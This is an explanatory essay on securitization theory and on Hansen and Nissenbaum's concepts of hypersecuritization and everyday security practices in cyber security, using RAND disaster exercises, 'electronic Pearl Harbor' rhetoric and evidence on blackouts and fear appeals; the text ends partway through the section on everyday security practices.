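# Hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification: three concepts from cyber-security scholarship and their use on AI catastrophe claims

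## Securitization theory and its extension to cyber security

Hypersecuritization, everyday security practices and technification are concepts from international security studies that describe ways speakers turn a technological danger into a matter of national survival. Lene Hansen and Helen Nissenbaum combined them in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009) to explain how officials, firms and experts talked about attacks on computer networks. A chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of International Cybersecurity* lists their article among the prime examples of its kind of research. The concepts may also fit newer warnings that artificial intelligence could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

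All three concepts presuppose securitization theory, which the Copenhagen School, a group around the scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, developed in the 1990s. In this theory, an issue is securitized when someone presents it as an existential threat and an audience accepts the claim, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified.

### Security as a speech act

During the 1980s researchers argued over what the word "security" should cover. Traditionalists reserved it for states and armies, while others wanted to include the economy, the environment and the welfare of individuals. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), thought the second group had no way to limit the concept. Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, for instance, had tied security to the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can threaten one of those needs, so almost anything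 becomes a security problem and the word no longer distinguishes security problems from other problems. Wæver also doubted two premises that this group had inherited from the traditionalists: that security exists before anyone talks about it, and that more of it is always better.

Wæver proposed to look at what people do when they use the word "security". Philosophers of language call an utterance a speech act when saying the words performs an action, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. Wæver argued that a state's representative performs a speech act when she calls some development a security matter. She moves it into a special category and so claims the right to stop it by whatever means are necessary. In support, Wæver quotes Thomas Hobbes, who held that whoever has the right to keep the peace also has the right to judge what the peace requires. Wæver concludes that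 "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so".

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) settled the names for the parts of the act. The *securitizing actor* makes the declaration. *Securitisation Theory* (Eroukhmanoff, 2018), a textbook introduction, adds that this actor needs the social and institutional power to carry the issue "beyond politics". The *referent object* is whatever the actor declares to be in danger and to have a claim to survive, such as a state or a nation. The *threat* must be existential, meaning it puts the referent object's survival in doubt. The *audience* is the people the actor has to convince. If they accept the claim, they tolerate *extraordinary measures* they would otherwise resist. *What kind of cyber security?* (Fichtner, 2018) quotes the 1998 book's summary of the reasoning: "If we do not tackle this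 problem, everything else will be irrelevant".

Wæver developed the idea by studying communist rule in Eastern Europe. The regimes were the securitizing actors, and their referent object was the survival of the socialist order and of themselves. They treated nearly all contact between their societies and the West as a threat, and their extraordinary measures ranged from police repression to, in the last resort, "friends with tanks". Wæver did not yet speak of an audience in 1995, but his account has a small one, the inner circle whose loyalty made repression possible. In earlier crises, a new leader took over and called for order, and the inner circle united behind the new leader, but in 1989 nobody wanted to make that call. Wæver argued that economic decline alone could not explain this, because the regimes had lacked popular legitimacy for a very long time. The speech act failed because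 the elites had now stopped believing too. He concedes that the collapse also surprised speech-act analysts, although their theory should have prepared them for it.

The concept of securitization includes the possibility of failure. An actor who invokes security raises the stakes, and if the attempt fails, the actor loses authority in general, not only on the issue at hand.

Wæver drew the idea of *desecuritization*, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political debate, from the same case. West German advocates of détente reasoned that an Eastern regime with less to fear would have fewer excuses for a crackdown. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" In his usage, secure and insecure people both have a security problem, but only the secure have a response to it. He recommends a third condition, in which there is no such problem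 and nobody thinks in terms of security at all. The 1998 book, as Hansen and Nissenbaum quote it, also calls desecuritization "the optimal long-range option".

Hansen pointed out in 2000 that a theory built on utterances misses threats that people don't voice. People under repression may keep quiet because naming what threatens them could put them in more danger. The theory can also be hard to apply in practice. The 1998 book allows for securitization in which nobody utters the word "security" and the reference to it is only metaphorical, but Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that the Copenhagen School never followed this up. An analyst therefore has to judge, case by case, whether a speaker who talks of disaster and urgency has securitized an issue.

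### From nonpoliticized to securitized

The 1998 book places public issues on a scale, with securitization at the far end. Hansen and Nissenbaum kept the scale but revised its beginning.

| Step | 1998 definition | Hansen and Nissenbaum's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpoliticized | The state does not deal with the issue, and nobody makes it a matter of public debate and decision | Consensus and technical measures regulate the issue, which attracts little attention from politicians or the media |
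| Politicized | The issue is part of public policy and requires government decisions and resources | Politicians and the media watch the issue closely and debate it, usually with several policies in contention, but without the urgency of a threat |
| Securitized | The authorities treat the issue as an existential threat and act fast, in ways that may break normal legal and social rules | Unchanged |

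They rewrote the first step for a logical reason. If the state does not deal with an issue and nobody discusses it in public, it is hard to see how it is a public issue at all. Once an issue is public, some form of regulation nearly always covers it, which already makes it politicized under the 1998 wording, so the first step applied to almost no public issues.

The new wording changes the test that separates the first step from the second, from whether the state acts (1998) to whether people argue about the issue (2009). An issue can now have detailed rules and still count as nonpoliticized, as long as specialists write the rules and nobody outside contests them. Much of what engineers call computer security fits that description. The scale therefore has a place for a field that the authorities regulate and the public ignores, but that somebody might one day securitize.

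### Sectors, and the case against a cyber one

The Copenhagen School divides security into military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors, with religion added later. It treats a sector as a lens for the analyst, or a way of talking, rather than as a separate region of the world. Sectors differ in their typical referent objects, their typical threats, and their "grammar", the characteristic way in which speakers connect the two. In the definitions that Fichtner quotes, the political sector concerns relationships of authority and recognition, the economic sector those of trade, production and finance, and the societal sector those of collective identity. A national or religious group that fears for its identity can thus be a referent object in its own right, even against the state that is supposed to protect it.

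The school also excludes social security, in the sense of welfare payments, from the field because it concerns individuals and is largely economic. It excludes investment securities because they share only the word with the field's other subjects. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite an objection from the political theorist Mark Neocleous, who argued that the architects of the New Deal in the 1930s spoke of economic security with the drama and urgency that the school requires.

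Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde discussed hacking in 1998, with the Pentagon as the securitizing actor and a catastrophic attack on critical infrastructure as the threat. They classed this as only an attempt at securitization, with "no cascading effects on other security issues", and saw no need to theorize a separate sector for it.

"Cascading" has two meanings in this literature. In 1998 it referred to the consequences of a securitization, in this case whether alarm about hackers changed how governments handled military, economic or other security questions. Hansen and Nissenbaum later also used it for the imagined disaster itself, in which one failing system brings down the next. A disaster story can describe many such failures without having changed how governments handle other security questions.

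They reply that events had made the dismissal out of date. They cite President Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure protection, the prominence of cyber security in the Department of Homeland Security, President Bush's 2003 *National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace*, and the NATO-backed cyber defence centre that opened in Estonia in 2008. They also point to connections with the established sectors. Armed forces had built their new doctrines on digital technology. The governments of China, Singapore and Myanmar justified limits on internet access as a defence of national culture and of the regime. Commerce, privacy and state surveillance had become entangled in disputes where every party claimed to speak for somebody's security.

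The evidence about connections directly answers the 1998 objection, which was that no such connections existed. The list of institutions is weaker. One of its four items, the Clinton commission, predates the 1998 book, though the list is supposed to show that events have overtaken the book. It is also unclear what the list proves, because the book gives two measures of successful securitization on the same page. The looser measure is that the threat is salient enough to have substantial political effects, and new departments and strategies surely count as that. By this measure, cyber security was plainly securitized by 2009. The stricter measure is that an audience tolerates the violation of rules that would otherwise bind the authorities. Governments routinely set up commissions and research centres and publish strategy papers without breaking any rules, so Hansen and Nissenbaum would have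 needed to show which rules the authorities had been allowed to break.

### From computer security to cyber security

Balzacq and Dunn Cavelty (2012) describe "cyber-security" as a fairly recent addition to a set of concepts and practices that go back decades, including information security, computer security, network security and critical infrastructure protection. The older terms stayed in use alongside it.

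Nissenbaum (2005) compared the older idea of computer security with the newer one of cyber security in *Where Computer Security Meets National Security*, four years before her article with Hansen. She traces computer security to computer science and engineering, where the concern is with individuals and their machines, and cyber security to the national security agencies and corporate owners of intellectual property. In the passages that Fichtner quotes, computer security deals with viruses, worms and other attacks that disable systems or corrupt their data. Cyber security deals with attacks on a society's infrastructure, such as utilities, banking and health care, and with dangerous groups that use networked computers as a staging ground.

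In that last case, a computer that carries a dangerous group's messages may be working perfectly, so the response falls to police and surveillance agencies rather than engineers. Security measures can also conflict. A user who hides her identity online protects herself from snoops but also removes a trail that investigators may want to follow. In 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum reported that firms were calling for action against digital anonymity in the name of security.

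Both ways of talking appear in an early American report, the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, paid for the study, though the report carries the usual notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the agency's position. Hansen and Nissenbaum credit it with one of the first uses of the term "cyber security", perhaps the first, though its overview uses the term "computer security". The report defines this in engineering terms as the protection of data against unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction, and the safeguarding of the systems themselves.

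The tone changes in the overview, where the committee begins "We are at risk" and warns a few lines later that a future terrorist may do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". The committee says it knows of no successful systematic attempt to subvert a critical computing system. It attributes this to a lack of people both capable and malicious, and expects that "our luck will soon run out". Hansen and Nissenbaum read these lines as classic securitizing prose, in which nothing has happened yet, something will happen soon unless we act, and the public is too complacent to notice. They find the same pattern in the council's 2002 sequel, subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*, where the council complains that the threats have grown and the defences have not.

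Apart from those lines, most of the council's overview and summary is about matters low on the scale. Vendors sell weakly protected systems because few customers outside defence and banking demand better ones, and ordinary buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. The remedies are better engineering, clearer requirements and independent evaluation, none of which requires an emergency. The committee also lists poor design and accident alongside deliberate attack as sources of danger. Wæver had pointed out that talk of security traditionally assumes a contest of wills with an opponent who intends harm, and a programming error involves no such opponent. The document's most quoted sentence, which mentions a terrorist, fits the traditional assumption.

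Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as computer security plus securitization. On this account, the technical content can stay the same, but securitization adds the claim that if the defences fail, the harm will extend well beyond the machine's owner.

### Networks and individuals as referent objects

Discussions of cyber security constantly present the network and the individual user as the things in danger, or referent objects, but neither fits easily into the Copenhagen School's theory. A network is a piece of equipment. Wæver wrote in 1995 that the concept of security refers to the state and that, as a concept, individual security does not exist. The 1998 book softened this position slightly but still held that mid-sized collectives, such as states and nations, make the most durable referent objects.

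The political scientist Ronald Deibert had divided the debate on cyber security into four discourses, on national security, state security, private security and network security, each with its own referent object and threats. Hansen and Nissenbaum agree that several discourses compete, but they think separating them hides how they compete. They argue that speakers gain attention by linking referent objects. The network becomes a security matter through the consequences of its failure for the economy, the state or society. For example, a speaker can alarm a parliament about failing routers by adding that payments will stop or that the government will lose touch with its citizens.

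Individuals need a similar link to a political community. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government invoked the war on terror to defend digital surveillance and the mining of personal data, and citizens' groups invoked privacy to oppose them. Hansen and Nissenbaum read this as a dispute over the contract between individual and state, rather than a conflict between national and private security. The citizens' groups appealed to basic civil liberties, and so to an idea of what a liberal state owes the people in it, not just to the inconvenience surveillance caused particular people. Each side offered its own version of the contract, and each linked the individual to a political community. Hansen and Nissenbaum draw here on an old tradition of political thought in which individuals give the state authority in exchange for protection, so any talk of the security of either one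 involves the other.

This claim is partly true by definition. If only a threat to a collective can count as a security issue, then a threat to a lone user does not qualify, whatever anyone says about it. The empirical part is that speakers repeatedly make these links, and that the links are what win political attention. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite documents that support this for the United States. They admit that most of their material is American, and they expect the links to take a different shape where speakers want to protect the regime itself.

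### What "constructed" means

Securitization theory is about how a danger, real or supposed, comes to be treated as a matter of survival that overrides normal politics. People bring this about with words, and others can refuse to go along. The theory doesn't address whether the danger is large, small or imaginary. For example, whether hackers could black out a country is a question for people who know about power grids. When Copenhagen School scholars say that actors "construct" security threats, they are therefore not accusing anyone of making things up, though outsiders often hear it that way. Hansen and Nissenbaum state that they study security as a political practice and not as "a material condition or a verifiable fact".

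Wæver, for example, argued against calling environmental damage a security issue, while granting that it was no less serious for being unintended. He worried that the label would lead people to think in terms of threat and defence and to leave the problem to the state. The school, then, tends to prefer that societies handle dangers through open debate, but this preference implies nothing about how big any particular danger is.

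Hansen and Nissenbaum identified three forms of securitization that they found especially striking in the cyber sector. Hypersecuritization relies on scenarios in which many severe harms cascade across society almost at once, on a scale with no precedent. Everyday security practices draw on ordinary people's experience to win their cooperation in security and to make the disaster scenarios believable. Technification presents an issue as one that only technical experts can resolve, to serve aims that everyone supposedly shares.

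## Hypersecuritization, the scenario of cascading disaster

Barry Buzan introduced the term "hypersecuritization" in 2004 for a tendency to exaggerate threats and resort to excessive countermeasures. In 2009, Hansen and Nissenbaum kept the term but removed exaggeration from its definition.

They objected to "exaggerated" because it implies that an analyst can compare the threat as presented with the real threat, and their approach covers only the presentation. They also thought the word described an audience's reaction rather than the scenario, since people call a warning exaggerated when it hasn't convinced them.

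The point about audiences is the weaker of the two. In 2002 the US government convinced Congress with its claims about Iraqi weapons stockpiles, and Congress authorized a war. The invading forces then found no such stockpiles. That securitization was both successful and exaggerated, so "exaggerated" can't just mean "unsuccessful".

The 2009 definition also omits Buzan's excessive countermeasures, without comment. "Excessive" has the same defect as "exaggerated", because it implies that somebody knows the right amount. But without this half of the definition, an analyst can identify hypersecuritization from a scenario alone, without checking whether anyone acted on it.

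### The four marks

Under the 2009 definition, a hypersecuritizing scenario has four features. It combines *many kinds of harm*, such as financial, military and social harm. The harms have *interlocking effects*, so one failure causes the next. They arrive at *near-instant speed*, which leaves no time to debate a response. They also have *no founding incident*, meaning there is no past disaster to measure the warning against.

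Every securitization is partly hypothetical, since it rests on the claim that something terrible will follow if nobody acts. Hansen and Nissenbaum distinguish hypersecuritization from ordinary securitization by the speed and interlocking effects of the predicted disaster. The interlocking accounts for most of the scenario's political effect, because it ties a broken network to the economy and the state.

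Interlocking failures, in which one causes another, are easy to confuse with simultaneous ones. An attacker who hits ten systems on one morning can cause ten failures without any of them causing another. Hansen and Nissenbaum blur the difference when they write that attacks which are "not necessarily directly connected" would still have cascading effects through their size and timing. The difference matters when judging a scenario, because an engineer can examine a claim that one failure leads to another, while a claim about simultaneous attacks depends on what an adversary is able and willing to do.

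### RAND's "The Day After... in Cyberspace II"

Their main example comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. On March 23, 1996, about 60 people took part in an exercise at RAND's Washington offices, which Anderson and Hearn (1996) described for the Pentagon's research agency in *An Exploration of Cyberspace Security R&D Investment Strategies for DARPA*. The exercise used the "Day After" format, which RAND had earlier used to study nuclear proliferation, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The participants were therefore thinking about computers in a format built for nuclear crises.

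The scenario Hansen and Nissenbaum report includes many kinds of harm. Unspecified Russians loot European and American banks electronically. Viruses cause financial havoc and make planes and trains crash. Airbases lose power, cash machines and news broadcasts malfunction, and somebody manipulates the stock market. These incidents involve both private firms and public authorities, and both economic and military affairs, which security studies normally treats separately.

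The evidence of interlocking is weaker. Most items on the list have no stated causal link to one another, and a single well-organized attacker could have caused each of them separately. A RAND exercise from the previous year had a clearer causal chain. Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996) describes a scenario in which the cash machines of Georgia's two largest bank chains start to malfunction, causing the banks' networks to shut down. In the same scenario, CNN reports that Iran may have hired computer experts to threaten Western economies, and shortly afterwards loses its satellite signal.

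The 1996 list gives no timetable, and the events of the earlier exercise unfold step by step during a crisis. Later scenarios moved much faster. In 2010 Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and Robert Knake imagined an attack that destroys or seriously disrupts all US infrastructure within fifteen minutes and kills thousands. In a paper discussed below, the communication scholar Sean Lawson cites their scenario as an especially ominous case in a long series.

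The fourth mark fits fully, because nothing like the whole sequence had happened by 1996 or has happened since, though some of its parts have. Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, mention the hacking of Ukrainian power grids and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank as events that match the old warnings, but neither set off a chain of failures across the rest of society.

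It isn't clear that the exercise was a securitization. A planner who says "suppose the banks fail" makes no prediction and asks for no emergency powers. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, a brief on the earlier exercise, call the problem hypothetical and allow that commercial developers might build adequate protection on their own. They also report that participants took the danger far more seriously as they learned about it and debated it. The participants may have discovered real weaknesses, or vividly imagining a disaster may have alarmed them. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from the brief which explanation is right. But RAND wanted the work to help build a national consensus on strategy, and the participants were senior officials and executives, so the exercise did reach an audience whose acceptance mattered.

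Twenty years later, *Inside the Pentagon's Secretive Preparations for a 'Cyber 9/11'* (Tilghman, 2016) described a scenario of the same form. It begins when up to 10 million people in the Midwest lose power and card payments stop working. A Texas refinery then spills oil along the Gulf coast, several California ports shut down, and attacks on military networks threaten the systems that monitor North American airspace.

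### Nuclear war, environmental collapse and pandemics

Nuclear war has most of the same features. It would be fast and destroy nearly everything at once, and the full exchange that Cold War strategists feared never took place. But the strategists could refer to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Hansen and Nissenbaum describe as a yardstick for what nuclear war would mean. Those two bombings were far smaller than a war with thousands of warheads, so a founding incident evidently need not match the predicted disaster in size. It does have to be an accepted case of the same thing, from which people can scale up, and people warning of cyber disaster had no such case.

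Environmental and cyber warnings both concern an entire system whose loss would affect everyone, but the disasters differ in speed. Environmental damage usually builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold and events accelerate, and the slow phase leaves time for ordinary politics. Environmental campaigners can also show people melting ice caps and dead forests, whereas there is almost nothing to photograph when a network fails.

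Hansen and Nissenbaum add that both kinds of warning stress irreversibility, because nobody can fully recreate an extinct species or a lost digital system. This is much more convincing for species, since companies keep backups and utilities restore power after blackouts. A cyber disaster would be irreversible only if it caused lasting damage beyond the computers, such as deaths or a war.

The 2009 article mentions pandemics only in a footnote, describing them as equal to cyber disasters in speed but easier to contain within parts of the world. COVID-19 made that contrast look doubtful in 2020, when the virus reached nearly every country within months and governments closed schools, borders and businesses. Even so, it spread far more slowly than the fifteen-minute disaster Clarke and Knake describe, and people who warn of pandemics can cite the 1918 influenza as a precedent.

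### What follows from a missing precedent

Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that the lack of a founding incident has two opposite effects. It invites the charge of exaggeration, because the speaker describes an enormous disaster but can't point to even a smaller one that has happened. It also makes the warning hard to refute, because a critic can't prove that the disaster is impossible, and the harm would be enormous if the critic were wrong.

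The two sides rarely settle the matter because, without past cases to check their numbers against, each can keep adjusting them. Suppose a speaker warns of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion and puts its chance at 1 percent a year, which gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year. If a critic persuades everyone that the chance is ten times smaller, the expected loss falls to $1 billion a year. The speaker can then restore the original figure by describing a disaster ten times as large.

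Predictions of cascading disaster are older than computers. In the 1920s and 1930s, air-power theorists predicted that bombing would paralyse industrial societies because modern cities depended on tightly connected systems. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011), drawing on the historian Joseph Konvitz, describes their argument that the absence of past collapses didn't prove collapse was impossible. When New Yorkers stayed calm through several power failures in the 1930s, the theorists replied that a deliberate attack would have turned out differently.

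Their reply was logically sound, and it is also why uneventful years weaken a warning only slightly. A quiet decade is compatible with the claim that a catastrophe could happen, but if a speaker says that it will happen soon, as the National Research Council did in 1991, each quiet year counts against that timing.

Some speakers supply the missing precedent by pointing to events that have already happened. Amit Yoran, who had led the cyber security division of the Department of Homeland Security, said that a "cyber-9/11" had taken place "but it's happened slowly so we don't see it". Lawson reports that part of Yoran's evidence was a series of intrusions into the computers of government agencies and contractors. This gave Yoran a founding incident, but without near-instant speed, the comparison with September 11 loses most of what made it frightening.

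### What "electronic Pearl Harbor" supplies

Most speakers who warn of a cyber disaster borrow an incident from another field. Winn Schwartau, a computer security writer, warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and Defense Secretary Leon Panetta brought the phrase new attention in 2012. Hansen and Nissenbaum see such analogies as a way to make up for the lack of a past cyber disaster. Lacy and Prince likewise observe that the "re-animation" of past events makes threats that nobody has yet seen more concrete and credible.

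The comparison to Pearl Harbor links the warning to a specific date and familiar pictures. It also suggests an enemy who attacks by surprise and a government that should have been ready, so anyone who doubts the warning risks looking like the officials of 1941. It implies a response too, since the United States answered the real attack by going to war.

Anyone who accepts the Pearl Harbor analogy has a reason to fear a surprise attack, but not a reason to expect a cascade. Japanese aircraft sank ships and killed more than 2,000 people at a naval base, but American banks, railways and power stations went on working. The events of 1941 therefore can't be used to judge whether one computer failure would lead to another across the whole country.

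*Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a study of American public debate from 1991 to 2016, found that the phrase kept a largely stable meaning, centred on catastrophic physical damage. Government officials did most to spread it, and news media repeated their claims uncritically, although the claims often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack. In 2015, however, Admiral Michael Rogers, the director of the National Security Agency, applied the phrase to the hack of Sony Pictures, which harmed one film company. The same year, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, told Congress that "Cyber Armageddon" was not a realistic picture of the threats the country faced.

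The study also takes up a complaint that many made after Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election, that fixation on a cyber Pearl Harbor had led the United States to watch for the wrong threat. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, suggest that a real attack will probably start with an innocent-looking email and then differ from what the scenarios led people to expect. The complaint is plausible, but it assumes that officials with fewer blackout scenarios in mind would have paid more attention to election interference, which is hard to establish.

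The comparison also has defenders. Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a collection on historical analogies, includes a chapter titled "Why a Digital Pearl Harbor Makes Sense . . . and Is Possible".

### Threat inflation, macrosecuritization and precaution

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger than the evidence supports. In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist. They inflated a number, and no cascade came into it. Conversely, a cascading scenario could be accurate. An analyst therefore needs evidence about the world to find threat inflation, but only the text of a scenario to find three of the four marks of hypersecuritization. (To confirm the lack of a founding incident, the analyst must also look at history.)

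Buzan and Wæver proposed the term *macrosecuritization* in 2009 for threats that speakers frame at the scale of whole civilizations or of humanity. The Cold War is a standard example, since each side fitted many local conflicts into one struggle over the survival of a way of life. "Macro" refers to the size of the referent object, and "hyper" refers to how the harm unfolds. RAND's scenario was hypersecuritizing at a fairly ordinary scale, because it threatened mainly the United States and its allies. A warning of slow environmental decline that endangers everyone on Earth would be macrosecuritizing but not hypersecuritizing, and warnings of nuclear war can be both.

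Precautionary reasoning follows the rule that a lack of proof is no reason to wait when harm could be severe or irreversible. Regulators apply it to drugs and chemicals through routine procedures, without declaring an emergency. A cascading scenario can describe harm severe enough for the rule to apply, but people can accept the scenario and reject the rule, or apply the rule to something as undramatic as a food additive. Hansen and Nissenbaum acknowledge in a footnote that their subject resembles the work of Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist of catastrophic risk. They leave his work aside because policymakers and scholars in this field mostly spoke of "security" rather than "risk".

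### How exaggeration came back

Later authors have not kept to the revised definition. Lacy and Prince explain hypersecuritization as the expansion of a security problem to a point where people may exaggerate threats and take excessive countermeasures. They attribute this definition to Hansen and Nissenbaum, but it is close to Buzan's wording, which Hansen and Nissenbaum had rejected. Lacy and Prince also write that people use the past to legitimate hypersecuritizations. Hansen and Nissenbaum had said this of most securitizations in their 2009 article, but they treated cyber security as the exception.

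Thumfart (2022), in *The (Il)legitimacy of Cybersecurity*, similarly uses "hyper-securitization" to mean exaggerated securitization and cites the 2009 article. He connects it to threat inflation, which he attributes partly to widespread fear of rapid technological change and partly to security experts who stand to gain money or power.

These authors probably return to the older meaning because they want to oppose hypersecuritizations. A historian who asks how cyber security entered national strategy can describe the four marks without judging how large the danger is. Lacy and Prince, however, call countering hypersecuritizations the first task of critical scholars, which is hard to justify if the warnings are accurate. Hansen and Nissenbaum have a similar aim, since they conclude that scholars should assess cyber securitizations and possibly counter them.

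The objection that such scenarios cut debate short depends on the size of the threat, because a shorter debate may be justified if a disaster really is close. Thumfart openly accepts this. He adapts the just securitization theory of Rita Floyd, who considers the Copenhagen School analytically strong but normatively weak. In her theory, securitization is legitimate only if it has a reasonable chance of averting a threat to basic human needs. Thumfart infers that, by this standard, cyber securitization is legitimate only when it protects critical infrastructure. Applying this test requires first finding out whether the infrastructure is in danger.

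### How societies have behaved when infrastructure failed

Lawson sets aside the hardest part of that question by granting, for the sake of argument, that hackers could disable critical infrastructure on a massive scale. He examines only the next step in the scenarios, where the economy, society or civilization collapses. That step is a claim about interlocking effects, which can be compared with the historical record.

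His most extreme evidence comes from wartime bombing. Studies after the Second World War found that bombed populations suffered terribly but that little looting or chaos followed. In Hiroshima, survivors began rescue work within minutes. Within a day, people had restored electricity to some areas, and employees of the city's twelve banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments.

Blackouts are closer to the cyber scenarios. The one in August 2003 cut power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada for two days and cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Lawson found few deaths attributed to it, though one report counted as many as eleven. A sociologist who observed New York during the blackout saw no panic or rise in crime, and residents directed cars where the traffic lights had failed. On September 11, 2001, nearly half a million people left Lower Manhattan in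 a largely self-organized evacuation. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, some people looted, but far more helped one another.

This is good evidence against the idea that people panic when the power fails, but weaker evidence about the largest scenarios. Most of these disasters were short or local, and people elsewhere could send food, fuel and repair crews. A country that lost power everywhere for a month would have less outside help, and staying calm would not provide drinking water. Counts of deaths directly attributed to a blackout can miss others, such as sick people who die in the heat. A society can also hold together through an event that kills a great many of its members, as Hiroshima did.

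Lawson also gives evidence that fear of collapse can itself be harmful. Before the Second World War, air-power theorists' predictions made British leaders afraid of massive German bombing. According to the historian Tami Davis Biddle, this fear was a major factor in their decision not to act against Hitler sooner.

### How audiences react to doom scenarios

Lawson argues that cyber security advocates turn to doom scenarios partly out of frustration that the public and policymakers pay so little attention. In 2016, he and three colleagues at the University of Utah examined whether such scenarios work by studying reactions to *American Blackout*, a film that the National Geographic Channel broadcast in October 2013. In the film, a cyberattack leaves the United States without power for ten days.

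The team collected 16,501 Twitter posts with the film's hashtag, from the first night and about twelve hours afterwards. Two coders classified a random tenth of them, 1,649 posts in English. About 36 percent of these posts conveyed that the writer felt likely to be affected by such an attack, and 26 percent that the writer felt it would do great harm. Only 20 percent mentioned any response to the threat, and none mentioned anything individuals could do to prevent an attack. About 16 percent were fatalistic or expressed a wish to avoid the subject, and these reactions were more common in posts that described the threat as likely or severe. Lawson and his colleagues concluded that extreme scenarios without useful advice can be counterproductive.

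The study's design can't support that conclusion. It had no comparison group that watched a milder film, or the same film with advice added. About 70 percent of the posts repeated someone else's, so a single popular remark could be counted many times and make the statistical associations look stronger than they are. Some viewers who posted that they wouldn't survive may also have been joking.

A much larger body of experiments suggests the opposite. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to get people to follow a recommendation. The articles contained 248 separate samples with 27,372 participants, and each compared people who saw a fear appeal with a suitable comparison group. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations,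 a modest effect. This means the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the idea behind the Twitter study. Messages worked better when they assured people that the recommended action would help or that they could carry it out. But messages without this assurance did not backfire, and the team found no circumstances in which fear appeals did. They also did not find that the most frightening messages worked worse than moderately frightening ones.

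There is no good evidence that *American Blackout* made viewers less willing to act, though it may have wasted an opportunity by offering so little advice. The experiments mostly concern things that people can do for themselves, such as cancer screening or exercise, whereas a minister who describes a national blackout wants voters to accept a policy. Neither study measured whether fear makes an audience tolerate extraordinary measures, which is the question that matters most for securitization theory.

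A milder criticism is that doom scenarios take attention away from other work. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) made this case after British newspapers reported that a cabinet minister, Pat McFadden, would warn that Russia was ready to "cripple Britain" with cyberattacks. It accepted that the risks McFadden described were real and significant, but objected that constantly escalating such language distracts from more urgent and practical priorities. This argument can hold even if the scenario is accurate and the audience isn't fatalistic, but it needs evidence of which practical work was neglected.

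### The reply that disaster is underrated

Lacy and Prince use the term "cyber catastrophists" for people who think dismissing the warnings is the greater error, and note that few of them expect a digital disaster to match the violence of nuclear weapons. The catastrophists argue that fear of retaliation may deter states from a devastating cyberattack, but a group without territory has less to lose, and a state could secretly help it. Clarke and Knake doubt that deterrence works well even between states. They also complain that the US government was preparing to attack other countries' networks while its policies left its own country impossible to defend.

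Other catastrophists describe disasters that need no attacker. The French philosopher Paul Virilio wrote of the "integral accident", a local failure that becomes global because everything is connected. This happened in at least a mild form in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers within hours and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. The harm was almost immediate and took many forms, but most services recovered within days. Catastrophists can cite the outage as proof that failures spread quickly between sectors, while sceptics can point to the recovery as evidence that societies cope with such failures.

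Lacy and Prince borrow the idea of "organized irresponsibility" from Beck, who described how government, industry and researchers negotiate among themselves what counts as rational and safe. They ask whether the same happens with digital risks. If it does, a scholar who only exposes alarmism may help the institutions that are failing to prevent a disaster. Claims that a system is safe also come from interested parties, and they deserve the same scrutiny as claims that it is about to collapse.

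This is a fair correction to a literature that examines alarm much more closely than reassurance. The correction is weaker where Lacy and Prince report the catastrophists' further view that the coming disasters "wouldn't look like anything we can currently imagine". Engineers could check RAND's scenario because it named banks, trains and airbases, but they can't check a disaster that nobody can imagine. The charge of organized irresponsibility is easier to investigate because it concerns existing arrangements. A researcher can find out who sets the security standard for a power company's software, whether anyone outside the industry reviews it, and who bears the losses if it proves too low.

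## Everyday security practices, or enlisting users and firms

In 1991 the National Research Council complained that very few people outside the security profession had ever experienced a computer security incident, and that most people found the subject hard to relate to. By 2002 most Americans had come across a computer virus, or at least a scare about one. Hansen and Nissenbaum observe that people who warn of cyber threats, including firms and private organizations as well as governments, use such experiences. They call this *everyday security practices*.

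These speakers want ordinary people to help protect the network, for instance by installing updates and ignoring strange emails, and to find disaster scenarios believable. In RAND's 1996 exercise, for example, Russians looted Western banks. Hansen and Nissenbaum suggest that this scenario may seem much more credible to someone who has experienced credit card fraud.

A speaker can pursue either aim without the other. A bank that tells customers to check the web address before they log in wants their cooperation and does not need to mention a national disaster. A minister who brings up card fraud in a speech about attacks on the power grid wants to be believed and may ask listeners only for their support.

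### How experience persuades

The Copenhagen School defined the audience only briefly. Hansen and Nissenbaum cite the political scientist Thierry Balzacq, who argued that speakers succeed when they fit their language to the audience's experience. They also borrow the French philosopher Louis Althusser's idea of *interpellation*, in which addressing people as a certain kind of person invites them to see themselves as one. A leaflet for "responsible computer owners", for example, gives its readers that identity and the duties that come with it. But speakers have to work with identities that people already recognize, such as customer, parent or citizen.

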